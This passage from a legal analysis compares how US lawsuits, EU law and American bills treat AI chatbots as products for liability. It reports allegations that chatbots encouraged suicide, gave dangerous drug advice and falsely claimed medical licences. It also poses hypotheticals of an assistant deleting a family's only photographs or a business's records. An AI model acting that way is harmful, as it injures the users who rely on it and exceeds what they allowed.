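Newer complaints also apply the product label to harm suffered by people other than the user. Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026 over a school shooting in British Columbia, pleading both negligence and strict product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The victims need not have used ChatGPT, since Florida and many other states let injured bystanders bring product claims. But the families' most damaging allegation is that employees had warned that the user was dangerous and the company did nothing. Whether that was negligent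 depends on what people at OpenAI knew and did, so calling ChatGPT a product adds little to that allegation.

The same goes for a widow's suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By October 2026 the two sides were also arguing about free speech, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

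Some plaintiffs describe chatbots as unlicensed doctors. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose after taking ChatGPT's advice on combining drugs are suing OpenAI under strict liability, which treats the chatbot as a defective product, and also for practising medicine without a licence. They don't have to choose between the two claims. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over unlicensed medical practice in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots claimed to be licensed practitioners and gave licence numbers.

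Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. A North Carolina couple also brought a product liability claim against Google over Gemini on their 13-year-old daughter's school laptop (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). In that case the school stands between the developer and the user, as deployers often do, but a product claim lets the family sue the developer directly.

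### Can a conversation be defective?

Google has made the main objection to the product label, in a suit by a father whose son killed himself after using Gemini. In a May 2026 motion, it argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not a suitable subject for product liability. An engineer can examine what made a toaster catch fire, but a chatbot's reply depends on everything the user has typed and partly on chance, and the company may have changed the model since. Two users of the same design can have entirely different conversations, only one of them harmful.

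Part of this objection is weaker than it sounds. Cars also behave differently with different drivers, and courts still ask whether the cars' shared design was reasonable. The decision not to check ages likewise applied to every user of Character A.I. The objection is much stronger when a plaintiff can't point to a feature like that and alleges only that the model said the wrong thing, because the claim is then really about content, not design.

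K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes plaintiffs' lawyers drafting complaints around guardrails, default settings and marketing, so that a case looks like a dispute about a defective product instead of one about content. This approach suits a chatbot better than a book, because no author chose the chatbot's words. The company's training and settings made some replies likelier than others, so the words are partly a result of design. That helps the plaintiffs answer the possible objection that they are only relabelling a dispute about content.

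Critics also worry about what companies would do to avoid liability. A developer strictly liable for conversations about suicide might make its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject, even with people who would benefit from talking about it. Age checks would burden adults as well as children. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", or that early wins like Garcia's could turn out to be false hope.

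A large negligence verdict would push a developer to restrict what its chatbot says, even if the law didn't treat the chatbot as a product. Strict liability makes this pressure somewhat worse because careful testing is no longer a complete defense. Legislators could decide by statute whether a chatbot is a product, but a court would still have to decide whether the First Amendment protects its output.

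Winning on that point could hurt developers in defamation suits such as *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), listed in the table. Defamation depends on somebody being responsible for a false statement, and a company that has persuaded one court that its chatbot's words are the company's speech will find it awkward to argue in another that nobody said them. This may be why Character Technologies relied on its users' right to listen.

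## European law, 2017 to 2026: from electronic persons to products

Judge Conway had to work out from a few older cases whether a chatbot app could be a product. European lawmakers could settle the question by statute, and in 2024 they classed software in general as a product. In 2017, the European Parliament had suggested instead that the most advanced robots might become legal persons and pay for the damage they caused.

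In the European Union (EU), the European Commission proposes laws. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then amend and adopt them. Parliament can also ask the Commission for a proposal by passing a non-binding resolution. Laws and resolutions both begin with recitals, paragraphs that give the lawmakers' reasons.

### "Simple tools" and "electronic persons"

The idea came from a draft report that Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote for Parliament's legal affairs committee, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016). She said that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as "simple tools in the hands of other actors". If a robot decides for itself, she argued, the traditional liability rules cannot identify who should pay, a problem close to Matthias's responsibility gap. She concluded that these rules were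 insufficient and that it was becoming urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status.

Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 February 2017. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is more cautious than the draft on almost every point that matters for liability:

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are less and less simple tools | So the ordinary rules are insufficient | So it is a question whether the ordinary rules are sufficient |
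| The robot becomes more autonomous | Other parties' responsibility falls | The trainer's responsibility rises |
| Who is responsible for now | Not stated | A human, not a robot |
| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations", including paying for damage | Pay for damage, "in the long run" |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | The Commission should assess strict liability against an approach based on managing risk |

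The second row matters most because, under the draft, a company could have reduced its share of responsibility by building a more independent machine. Members of Parliament kept the premise that an autonomous robot is more than a tool but reversed the draft's conclusion about who pays.

Delvaux's draft proposed a compensation fund that would pay victims and could also receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. Parliament deleted the second half of that sentence but left the first half unchanged, so the resolution still describes a fund that would "not only" guarantee compensation, without stating its other purpose.

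Electronic personhood was the last of six options that Parliament asked the Commission to study, after compulsory insurance and several kinds of fund. Delvaux told Politico's Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate and that the answer might be that "it is not a good idea".

### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, organised the opposition. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign because the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, which might include legal personality for robots. By Delcker's count, 156 experts from 14 countries had signed by April. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by a legal scholar who signed, puts the number at 257 by June.

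The signatories disputed Parliament's premise that autonomy made it impossible to hold humans liable. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports that they attributed this premise to a view of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". Speakers at the Utrecht seminar added that people could still trace human involvement in what robots did. The legal scholar who reported on the seminar for RENFORCE Blog also asked how anyone could tell when a computer is "taking decisions", since even a simple program that follows fixed rules might qualify.

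The letter also argued that no existing kind of legal person suits a robot. A robot modelled on a human being would acquire human rights, which the signatories thought would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. The company model requires human beings to direct the company. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) reports that the signatories instead wanted an "actionable framework" for AI and robotics.

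The human rights argument was weak against the text Parliament passed, because members had already deleted the draft's "specific rights", and companies are legal persons even though they cannot marry or vote. Delvaux replied that the report had never proposed human rights for robots. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she also said she personally preferred to put responsibility on whoever is best placed to prevent the risk.

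Nevejans had a better argument about money. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," she told Delcker. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called the idea "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility", and Delcker reports that some manufacturers supported it. But companies could have limited their liability without electronic personhood. Another of the six options would have done this for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund, and it would have worked just as well if the robot was still called a tool.

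The Commission's strategy, published in April 2018, did not propose legal personality. A month earlier, its ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), had signalled their doubts about the vocabulary by putting "autonomous" in quotation marks in the title of their statement, *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*.

### A car that owes damages

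The Commission then asked a group of legal experts whether Europe's liability rules could cope with AI. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019) argued that an electronic person would need its own funds to pay damages, and this argument did most to end the proposal.

The experts used the example of a fully autonomous car that is itself liable for accidents. If the car has too little money or insurance to pay its victims, its legal status harms them, and they will try to sue whoever profits from the car, as people try to reach the shareholders behind a company with no assets. The experts called this "piercing the electronic veil". If the car can pay everyone in full, somebody must have supplied the money or the insurance premiums. Lawmakers could have required that without making the car a person,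 so its status is, in the experts' phrase, "a mere formality".

The imaginary AI-run company with 20,000 dollars and a 100,000-dollar debt illustrates the worse outcome in this dilemma. The argument does not depend on what the machine can do, so it works even if AI becomes far more autonomous than it was in 2019. But it assumes there is always an existing person worth suing. The experts thought harm from even fully autonomous technology could generally be traced to risks that existing people or companies had created. Where it could not, they thought new duties for existing people or companies were the better response.

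The experts also wanted to apply the rule for legal agents to autonomous technology without calling it an agent. They recommended that a company using such technology in place of human helpers be as liable as it would be for the helpers, so that it cannot reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with a program. Choosing a standard for the program's conduct is the main difficulty in treating software like an employee, and the experts suggested one. A court would compare the program with a human helper at first and, once such technology outperforms humans, with comparable technology that the company could have used. A customer whose records an assistant deleted could ask whether a good assistant would have deleted them. Vicarious liability remains a matter for national law, though, and the Commission never proposed this rule for the whole EU.

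The experts put more effort into naming the responsible party than into naming the machine. They found "owner", "user" and "keeper" unhelpful and preferred "operator", meaning whoever benefits from the technology and controls its risk. The owner of a self-driving car decides where it goes, but the company that updates its software may have more control over whether it crashes. Under the experts' proposal, whichever of them had more control over the risk would be strictly liable. In a co-written critique, the legal scholar Francesca Episcopo objected that the phrase "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" covered too many different applications for one set of rules.

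### Parliament rejects legal personality

An official told Parliament's legal affairs committee in January 2020 that the report was not Commission policy, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The report still persuaded Parliament, which passed a new resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), in October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution lists the report among its sources and repeats its conclusion almost word for word, changing the experts' "not necessary to give autonomous systems a legal personality" to "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems".

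In 2017 Parliament reasoned that the traditional rules fail if nobody can trace a robot's decision to a human. In 2020 it agreed that tracing might be impossible in practice but no longer thought this an obstacle to liability, because the law can hold liable the people who "create, maintain or control the risk". Parliament changed its view of what liability requires without having to decide that AI was less autonomous than it had thought.

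In a recital, Parliament warned that an operator might blame "an autonomous operation of his or her AI-system", a defence that California would ban five years later. The draft law attached to the resolution would have barred operators from escaping liability that way, made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, and presumed other operators to be at fault unless they could show they had taken care. Parliament also suggested "automated decision-making" as a less ambiguous term than AI. It described a user handing a decision to "an entity", meaning the company behind the software, which then applies an automated model on the user's behalf.

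### How the AI Act came to define AI

The Commission did not propose the operator law Parliament had asked for. Its first major proposal, in April 2021, was the AI Act, which imposes safety duties on companies and enforces them mainly through fines. The Act does not give injured people a general right to compensation, but its definitions still matter for liability because a court can treat a breach of its safety duties as evidence of carelessness or a defect.

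The definition of an AI system changed a good deal before the Act became law in 2024:

| | Proposal, 2021 | Final Article 3, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What an AI system is | "Software" | A "machine-based system" |
| How to recognise one | It uses a technique on an attached list: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, or statistics | It "infers" from its input how to generate its outputs |
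| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Operates "with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Whose objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| Organisation that puts it to use | "User" | "Deployer" |

A list of techniques was likely to go out of date, and it was also very broad, since an ordinary statistical calculation could have made a program an AI system. The final wording follows a definition developed at the OECD. The recitals add that this definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by humans. The definition therefore changes the outcome for a company running such a program, which has no duties under the Act.

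The Act's definition includes "autonomy", which helps determine which systems the rules cover but does not affect who bears the duties. Every duty in the Act falls on a human being, a company or a public body. By the reasoning of Delvaux's draft, including autonomy in the definition should have moved responsibility away from people.

The change from "user" to "deployer" is the closest European lawmaking has come to an experiment on names, because the two definitions are almost identical. Both cover anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The old word was confusing, because a hospital was the "user" of its triage software while a patient typing symptoms into it was not. "Deployer" makes it clearer that somebody chose to put the system into use. Some of the deployer's duties also grew during the negotiations, including a duty on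 certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, so comparing only the first and last versions could wrongly suggest that the new word caused the increase.

The vocabulary had been unsettled for some time. Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier Nart related to 2020/2014(INL)* shows that an amendment to the 2020 resolution listed "the producer, the deployer, the developer" among the parties who needed legal certainty, while the version Parliament adopted has "the producer, the operator".

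A few weeks after the Commission published its proposal, Philip Boucher of Parliament's research service warned members that such choices might matter. In *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021), he wrote that calling AI "trustworthy" makes it seem human and can "divert accountability" from the people responsible for its use. When something goes wrong, people may blame the machine instead of the organisation that gave it an unsuitable task.

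Boucher cited no experiments for this claim, and later experiments on agentive wording have given it only patchy support. He also praised the 2021 definition because it named specific techniques instead of relying on apparent intelligence. Lawmakers later replaced the techniques with autonomy and inference, which sound more like human qualities. His note shows that the concern was being discussed, but the final wording went against his advice.

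### Software becomes a product

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two further directives, which are laws that each member state must write into its own legal system. One replaced the EU's 1985 product liability law, which covered "movables" and electricity. Lawyers disagreed about whether that included software. The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), settles the question by adding software to the definition of a product.

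Under the recitals, the definition of a product includes AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them over the internet. This removes the objection that an online chatbot is a service. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a developer gains nothing by arguing that its system is too simple or too autonomous to be covered. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

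The directive treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that sells another firm's chatbot under its own brand is also liable as a manufacturer, because it presents itself as one. So is a company that substantially modifies someone else's system. A hospital or shop that merely uses the system is not a manufacturer and is not liable under the directive.

**Defects after release.** A manufacturer of ordinary goods can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the product. Under the new rules it remains liable for defects that come from updates or machine learning within its control, and for failing to supply necessary security updates. One recital states that a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behaviour that causes harm, which seems to cover cases like Matthias's lift.

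The lift maker's one remaining defence would be that the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the lift was under its control. The 2019 experts had wanted to exclude this defence for new technology, but lawmakers kept it and allowed each country to restrict it for particular products. The defence may succeed if a court describes the defect as stranding an executive on the 34th floor, which nobody could have discovered in advance, but fail if the court describes it as learning by making errors, which the maker knew the lift would do.

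**Evidence.** The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, and can require it in a form that a non-expert can follow. Several presumptions then help the victim, though the company may try to rebut them:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company does not disclose the evidence it must | The product was defective |
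| The product broke mandatory safety rules | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and defects of that kind typically cause such damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

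The last presumption suits AI particularly well because a victim does not have to explain how the system works, or even how its workings make the case difficult to prove. The presumption about safety rules connects the directive to the AI Act. Only duties already in force can trigger this presumption, so any delay to the AI Act's duties, such as the one the Commission proposed in November 2025, also delays some of the directive's help for victims.

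Suppose an AI assistant deletes the only copies of a family's photographs while freeing up space on their computer. The family asks for the system's records, and the developer ignores a court order to hand them over. The court then presumes that the system was defective, and the developer must pay the cost of recovering the files. Whether it must also pay for the family's distress depends on national law.

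### Who gains from the product label

The imaginary business that lost 100,000 dollars would get nothing under the directive, because only natural persons (human beings) can claim. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, and a recital applies this to data used professionally "even if not exclusively so". A self-employed photographer who keeps wedding commissions and family snapshots in one archive may therefore be unable to claim for either. Lawmakers feared that the courts would otherwise face too many cases.

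The directive does not apply to the North American disputes described earlier, but its limits show how much work the definition of damage does after everyone has agreed to call AI a product:

| Dispute | Would the directive cover a similar claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Business records deleted by an assistant | No | The victim is a company and the data are professional |
| Air Canada's refund advice | No | The loss was purely financial |
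| Workday's hiring software | No | Discrimination alone does not count as damage |
| Sewell Setzer's death | Probably, for the app's design | Death counts, and so does medically recognised psychological harm |

The last answer is uncertain because the directive makes a distinction similar to Conway's between an app and its words. Software is a product but "information" is not. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old law to a newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the victim would say that a defective product had generated it, and the developer would say that it was only information. The victim has the better argument, since the software's design made the answer likely, but no court has yet had the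 chance to rule on the new wording.

Where the directive does apply, it prevents some of the losses that Nguyen and colleagues worried about. The manufacturer owes the victim the full amount even if a careless third party contributed to the harm, so shifting blame from a developer to a user would not reduce the victim's compensation. Shifting blame to the victim still could, because a court may reduce compensation when the injured person was negligent. Companies cannot exclude their liability by contract, and member states may not cap it. In 2017 Parliament had been willing to consider limited liability for manufacturers who paid into a fund.

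According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They may also cover an older chatbot if an update or continuous learning substantially changes it after that date, since the change counts as a new release. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for the 27 member states to pass national laws implementing the rules. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

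### The AI Liability Directive

The other proposal of September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help people prove negligence without making anyone strictly liable. It would have covered fault-based claims against deployers as well as developers, for any harm that national law recognises, including discrimination and losses suffered by businesses.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. The proposal would also have helped victims with the difficult step of linking a person's carelessness to an AI's output. A court would have presumed this link if the victim proved the carelessness, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and showed that the output had caused the harm. The defendant could have rebutted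 the presumption. For AI systems that were not high-risk, it would have applied only where the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose the hospital triage system works as its developer intended, but the hospital ignores the instructions and uses it on children, although the developer tested it only on adults. A child with a serious infection receives a low priority score and suffers lasting harm. The system may not be defective, so the product directive may not help. The family can sue the hospital for negligence, but must show that using the system on a child, rather than some other weakness in the system, led to the low score. The AI Liability Directive would have let a court presume that link.

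The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and did so later that year. The family can still bring its claim, but it depends on its own country's rules of evidence. Some national courts already make such claims easier to prove, and EU law has separate provisions on the burden of proof in discrimination cases. The withdrawal most hurts people harmed by a deployer's careless use of a sound product, and businesses, which the product directive excludes. A company trading across the EU still faces 27 sets of rules on fault.

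The dispute over the withdrawal was about regulation, not about whether AI was a tool, an agent or a legal person. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who had steered the 2020 resolution and was now responsible for this proposal, said that only large technology companies would benefit from dropping it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, presented the decision as part of a wider effort to reduce red tape and denied that it was a response to American pressure. It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because a proposal can fail without it if governments are reluctant to adopt it. Both sides agreed that people and companies should answer for harm caused by AI, but they disagreed about how easy it should be to prove a case against them.

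## American bills that name AI a product

American judges still decide case by case whether software is a product, as Judge Conway did in the Garcia lawsuit. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle the question nationwide. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), Hawley said that parents can sue the maker when "a defective toy car breaks and injures a child", and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?"

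The comparison suggests strict liability, since the parents would not have to show that the toymaker was careless, but the bill's text is more mixed.

### A product that includes tools

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Durbin and Hawley, defines a "covered product" as any AI system. It defines an AI system as any software, data system, application, "tool" or utility that can use computational methods to make or help with predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. The bill therefore treats such a tool as a kind of product. Its definition of an AI system requires neither autonomy nor machine learning, so a formula that picks delivery routes might well qualify.

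The definition of "design" matters more for disputes about autonomy. It includes the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" in the system. A developer that argued its AI had done something nobody planned would be describing its own design, so the definition has some of the same effect as California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

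The first finding in Durbin and Hawley's bill is that AI systems are products that "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans". Delvaux started from a similar premise about decisions moving away from humans, but suggested a legal status of electronic persons.

The bill lists injury, death and property damage as harms, along with financial loss, damage to reputation, emotional distress and the "distortion of a person's behavior" in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The European directive excludes several of these.

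### Four claims against the developer

A claimant can use any of four claims, and each requires proof that the developer's failure, or the product's, caused the harm.

| Claim | What else the claimant must prove | Must the developer have been careless? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer did not take reasonable care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Yes |
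| Warnings | The developer did not take reasonable care to warn of a risk it knew about or should have foreseen | Yes |
| Express warranty | The developer made a definite statement about the product, and the product did not live up to it | No |
| Defective condition | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | No |

Two of the four product claims are based on negligence. For these, the claimant need not prove an alternative design if the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a product that breaks a safety law automatically counts as defective. Developers need not warn about open and obvious risks, but courts must presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18.

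The claim for a defective condition is the one that fits Hawley's toy car, because the developer is liable even if it took "all possible care". How strict the claim would be in practice depends on whether the plaintiff must show that a better design was available, and the bill is unclear on this. The alternative-design requirement applies to claims that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", which is the wording of the strict claim, but it cross-refers to the negligence claim about design. If courts applied the requirement to both, the strict claim would be much weaker, because a plaintiff who shows that a better design was available has nearly shown that the developer should have used it.

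The claimant must also show that the defect existed when the developer sold or distributed the product. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that this is hard to prove for systems that learn. European manufacturers remain liable for machine learning within their control after release, but the American bill has no such rule. A claimant could try arguing that each update to an online chatbot is a new distribution.

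### When the deployer pays

A deployer that uses the system as the developer intended is normally not liable. It becomes liable "as a developer" if it substantially modifies the system, or if its intentional misuse of the system causes the harm. Careless misuse does not trigger this liability, so a hospital that mistakenly ran triage software on the wrong patients could be liable only under state law.

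As an exception, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The deployer may then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is solvent and already in the lawsuit, the court must dismiss an innocent deployer from the case if the deployer asks. The exception would have prevented the worst result in the imaginary case of the AI-run company with $20,000, at least if a solvent business had deployed the system.

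The bill's definition of a deployer is surprisingly wide, covering anyone who uses an AI system for "personal or commercial use", whereas the EU's AI Act leaves out personal use. Henry Brown, who ordered an AI to rob a bank in the experiments, would be a deployer who had intentionally misused the product. That seems right, but the rule on missing developers, read literally, would also let someone sue a household that had innocently used a bankrupt company's chatbot. Courts would probably resist this, since the bill provides only that a deployer "may" be liable.

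The bill also uses a legal label that doesn't match its rule. Where developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion its own conduct caused. Liability limited to a party's own portion is several liability.

### State law and old injuries

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, not counting any time before they turned 18. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury. According to National Law Review, this retroactivity raises problems of fairness and due process. The objection is strongest against the strict liability claim, since companies already had to take reasonable care under state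 law.

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and at least one AI company, Bria AI, support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Supporters often describe Section 230 as the mistake Congress made with social media. National Law Review writes that the product label forecloses arguments for immunity under Section 230. That is doubtful, because the bill does not mention the section, and companies would surely still raise it.

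PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is leaving the Senate, so a new sponsor would have to join Hawley in reintroducing it.

### New Jersey's stricter product

On 5 October 2026, members of New Jersey's General Assembly introduced A5607, which also classes chatbots as products. They based it on *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill for state legislators to copy. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote the model for three advocacy groups: the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Winters, Williams and Bouffard wrote that "Chatbots are products, not people," and compared a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire.

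The model bill requires providers to make sure that nobody is hurt by using their chatbots. A provider must pay for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care and had no direct dealings with the user. The bill also treats chatbots as products in product liability actions.

The second rule goes beyond ordinary product liability because it does not mention a defect. The maker of a well-made kitchen knife is not liable when a careful cook slips, but a provider could be liable for an injury caused by the use of its chatbot even if the chatbot had no defect. The third rule adds little, since a claimant who can win by proving causation has no reason to prove a defect as well.

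A5607 keeps the same approach. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that providers would be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, and that the bill covers businesses that distribute chatbots as well as developers. Most of the other provisions concern privacy. Providers could not sell chat logs or use them for advertising, and could keep them for only two years, while the model bill allows ten. Each violation could cost a provider $5,000.

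Supporters of A5607 do not always describe it as a strict liability bill. *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) reports that Joe Danielsen, a sponsor who chairs the Assembly's public safety committee, told colleagues it would ensure providers were "taking care not to cause injury". His description fits negligence law, but under A5607 a provider would have to pay even if it had taken care.

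The committee approved the bill on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. A5607 then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it remained in mid-November. Paul Kanitra, the Republican who abstained, compared the bill's supporters to cavemen trying to stamp out fire. Pizarro writes that there were still questions about whether the bill would work and where it would apply.

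Other legislators have used the same model or similar wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) would make providers liable however careful they were, and Representative Foushee has introduced the *People-First Chatbot Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. Most chatbot bills take other approaches. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) count nearly 100 state bills in 2026 and sort their provisions under headings such as disclosure, age checks and data protection.

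### One wrong answer about medicine

The two versions of the product label lead to different results for the same injury. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot on her pharmacy's website whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood pressure tablets, and it answers that she can. She has a stroke, and her medical bills and lost wages come to $60,000. The developer had tested the chatbot thoroughly on questions about medicines, and the pharmacy used it as the developer intended.

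Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer's testing records would seriously weaken her design claim. She would have to show that the developer was careless despite this testing, perhaps by arguing that it could have made the chatbot check every answer against a database of drug interactions. Her warning claim has a similar problem, and the developer may also argue that any adult knows chatbots make mistakes. If the developer had advertised that the chatbot never missed a dangerous combination, she could win her warranty claim without proving carelessness, because the chatbot missed one.

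Otherwise she needs the strict claim, which depends on whether the chatbot was defective. If it often got this combination wrong, it probably was defective. If it had answered the same question correctly 10,000 times, the developer could argue that one error does not make a product defective, and some judges or jurors would agree. The pharmacy could leave the lawsuit, provided the developer was also a defendant and could pay.

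Under A5607, she would have to prove that she used the chatbot, that she suffered an injury, and that the answer caused it. The last point could still be hard to prove, because people with high blood pressure sometimes have strokes anyway. But the testing records and the 10,000 correct answers would be irrelevant. She could also sue the pharmacy, because it made the chatbot available.

| | AI LEAD Act, design or warning claim | AI LEAD Act, strict claim | A5607 |
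|---|---|---|---|
| Must she prove that the developer was careless? | Yes | No | No |
| Must she prove a defect? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Must she prove that the chatbot caused the stroke? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can she also recover from the pharmacy? | Only if the developer can't pay or can't be sued | Only if the developer can't pay or can't be sued | Yes |

A New Jersey court might be reluctant to go that far. The state's product liability statute requires proof that a product was not reasonably safe, and a judge could decide that legislators meant to keep that requirement when they called chatbots products. The label would then make the bill less strict than its other words suggest.

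A5607 is also narrower because only users can rely on its special rule. If the woman had asked on behalf of her father, and he had taken the remedy and had the stroke, he could not have relied on the rule, though he could still have brought an ordinary product liability claim. The AI LEAD Act would apply the same way whichever of them typed the question.

Neither bill would do much for the imaginary business that lost $100,000 when an assistant deleted its records. The AI LEAD Act mentions harm to businesses and counts financial loss as harm, but only attorneys general and individuals can sue under it, and its definitions treat individuals and corporations separately. The People-First model defines a "user" as a natural person. The European directive, which also names AI a product, excludes the business as well.

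If both bills passed, the stricter one would probably survive in New Jersey, because the federal bill allows stronger state protections.

### Services, platforms or tools

AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools, according to Giella. All three names make strict liability seem less applicable. Strict liability usually doesn't cover services, "platform" recalls the websites that Section 230 protects, and people tend to hold a tool's user responsible for what it does. But companies may use these words simply because they are accurate.

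A second New Jersey bill, A5090, introduced in May 2026, uses one of the industry's names for AI, "platform". It would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would give them a defence if they had made reasonable efforts. A5607, which uses "product", has no such defence. The two bills target different wrongs, though, so the names alone don't explain this difference.

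NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, made the industry's fullest case against the product label in its testimony against the Illinois bill. It argued that a brake pad stays the same after it leaves the factory and fails in predictable ways, while chatbots change with every update and the same answer can help one user and harm another. NetChoice concluded that nobody can predict every failure before release, and that strict liability would push companies out of the market instead of making chatbots safer. It preferred the existing law of negligence and fraud, under which it said liability "matches actual wrongdoing, not mere causation."

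The point about chatbots changing is the weakest of these, because the companies decide when to update them. Unpredictability makes strict liability seem harsh, but it is also a reason to make the company pay for the harm, since the company, unlike an injured user, can spread the cost over millions of users.

NetChoice has a stronger argument when it objects to liability without a defect. Ordinary product law doesn't go that far, and such a rule gives companies little guidance on how to avoid liability. NetChoice seems to overstate the problem when it suggests that a provider might have to pay even when a user ignored its warnings, because the provider must still have caused the injury. A clause in the People-First model also lets companies keep any defence that existing law gives them, which would presumably include the user's own fault.

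NetChoice also warned that the definition of a chatbot could cover search results, playlist descriptions and satnav directions. These are poor examples, because the definition requires the system to simulate conversation or personal interaction. An automated telephone menu is a better example, and a small shop that installed one could become a strictly liable provider.

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are also trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some key products. An exemption helps a company more than a favourable name does, because it applies whatever the law calls the chatbot.

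### Colorado drops "artificial intelligence"

Colorado's legislators rewrote their AI law within two years and changed the term for what it regulated. Governor Jared Polis signed the first version, Senate Bill 24-205, with reservations in May 2024 and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, Workforce Bulletin reported. The bill required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, such as software unfairly rejecting older job applicants.

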